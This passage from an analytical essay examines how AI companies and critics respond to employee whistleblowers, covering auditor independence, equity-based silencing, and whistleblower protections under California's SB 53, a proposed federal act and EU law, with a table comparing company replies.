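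An outside auditor could spare readers from having to take an employee's word. With OpenAI's permission, METR could examine what happened at Hugging Face and publish its findings. But auditors have motives and backers too. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes METR and similar groups as part of a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts", combining the partisan claim with a claim about backers. Part of its evidence is that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from the US government. That money goes to RAND, and the argument resembles the Daily Caller's description of the Atlantic Council as linked to Soros. A better objection would be that AI companies decide what METR sees and may withdraw access from an auditor who criticises them.

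Money can also give AI employees a reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused anyway. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. By the usual account, which Goertzel repeats, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Someone who gives up money to speak is less likely to be speaking for gain, although neither man's sacrifice shows that his forecast is accurate. Shares may also keep the public from hearing some of the best-informed warnings, because the employees with the most to lose have often been at a company longest and know the most.

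Some AI companies also voice the same fears as their critics, whereas Facebook never said that Instagram might be a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, called Amodei's warnings about AI "panic-inducing" and accused him of an "alarmist approach" as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026). Brundage wrote in 2024 that claims about the urgency of AI's dangers "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", and gave this as one reason for moving to a nonprofit (Fortune, 2024).

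Suspicious listeners can dismiss the same warning as advertising when it comes from an executive and as activism when it comes from a former employee. Either suspicion may be right about a particular person. But a listener who uses whichever one is convenient will never consider a warning worth checking, and learns nothing from who gives it.

### Legal protection for AI employees

Haugen first contacted a lawyer, according to *Frances Haugen*, a case study by AIWI, which helps AI employees find free legal advice. She could seek protection through the SEC because she alleged that Facebook had misled investors. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe may have no legal violation to report, and the right-to-warn signers complained that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers illegal conduct.

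California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but their protection does not depend on their motives. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

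SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. Permitted recipients of a report include the state attorney general, federal authorities and the employee's own managers, but not journalists, the public or a private auditor, so posts on X and messages to METR would not qualify. If Korbak, Wang or Balesni had also warned their managers about a specific danger, they might have a claim. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. To do that, OpenAI would have to produce the details it has so far withheld.

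The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive treats motive as irrelevant, and the AI Act extends it to reports that a company has broken the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law would probably offer little protection if a Californian employer then fired the engineer.

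All three measures protect someone who reports a specific danger to an official much better than someone who warns the public that the whole industry is on the wrong course. Public warnings of this kind have attracted far more attention, and the people who give them still depend largely on their savings and their employer's restraint.

### The earlier pattern applied to AI companies

In the eight earlier cases, companies mostly used whichever of the five replies were easy to make. The AI cases fit this less well:

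| Case | Replies that were easy to make | Made by the company | Made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-warn signers (2024) | None obvious | None | None, though a journalist called them vague |
| Coxon, Anthropic (2026) | Expertise challenge; backer claim | None | Backer claim |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI (2026) | Personnel-record claim | Personnel-record claim | None |

The companies used one of the three easy replies available to them, compared with ten of thirteen in the earlier cases. As those cases would suggest, OpenAI cited misconduct when it had dismissed people, and did not question the expertise of researchers who had plainly done the work. Coxon's publicist also prompted a claim that Coxon had backers, as Haugen's had. But Amodei and Hubinger largely accepted Coxon's allegations, whereas in every earlier case the company disputed the allegations or their importance.

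Anthropic may have behaved differently because it had voiced the same fears for years and would have looked foolish attacking an employee for repeating them. Another possible reason is that Coxon had resigned, so the company had no dismissal to justify. OpenAI was just as restrained towards the right-to-warn signers, which makes the second explanation a little more likely. But three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and a single hostile statement from Anthropic about Coxon would have doubled the number of easy replies the companies used. A better test would be how Anthropic treated a safety researcher it had dismissed, or one who accused it of something it denies.
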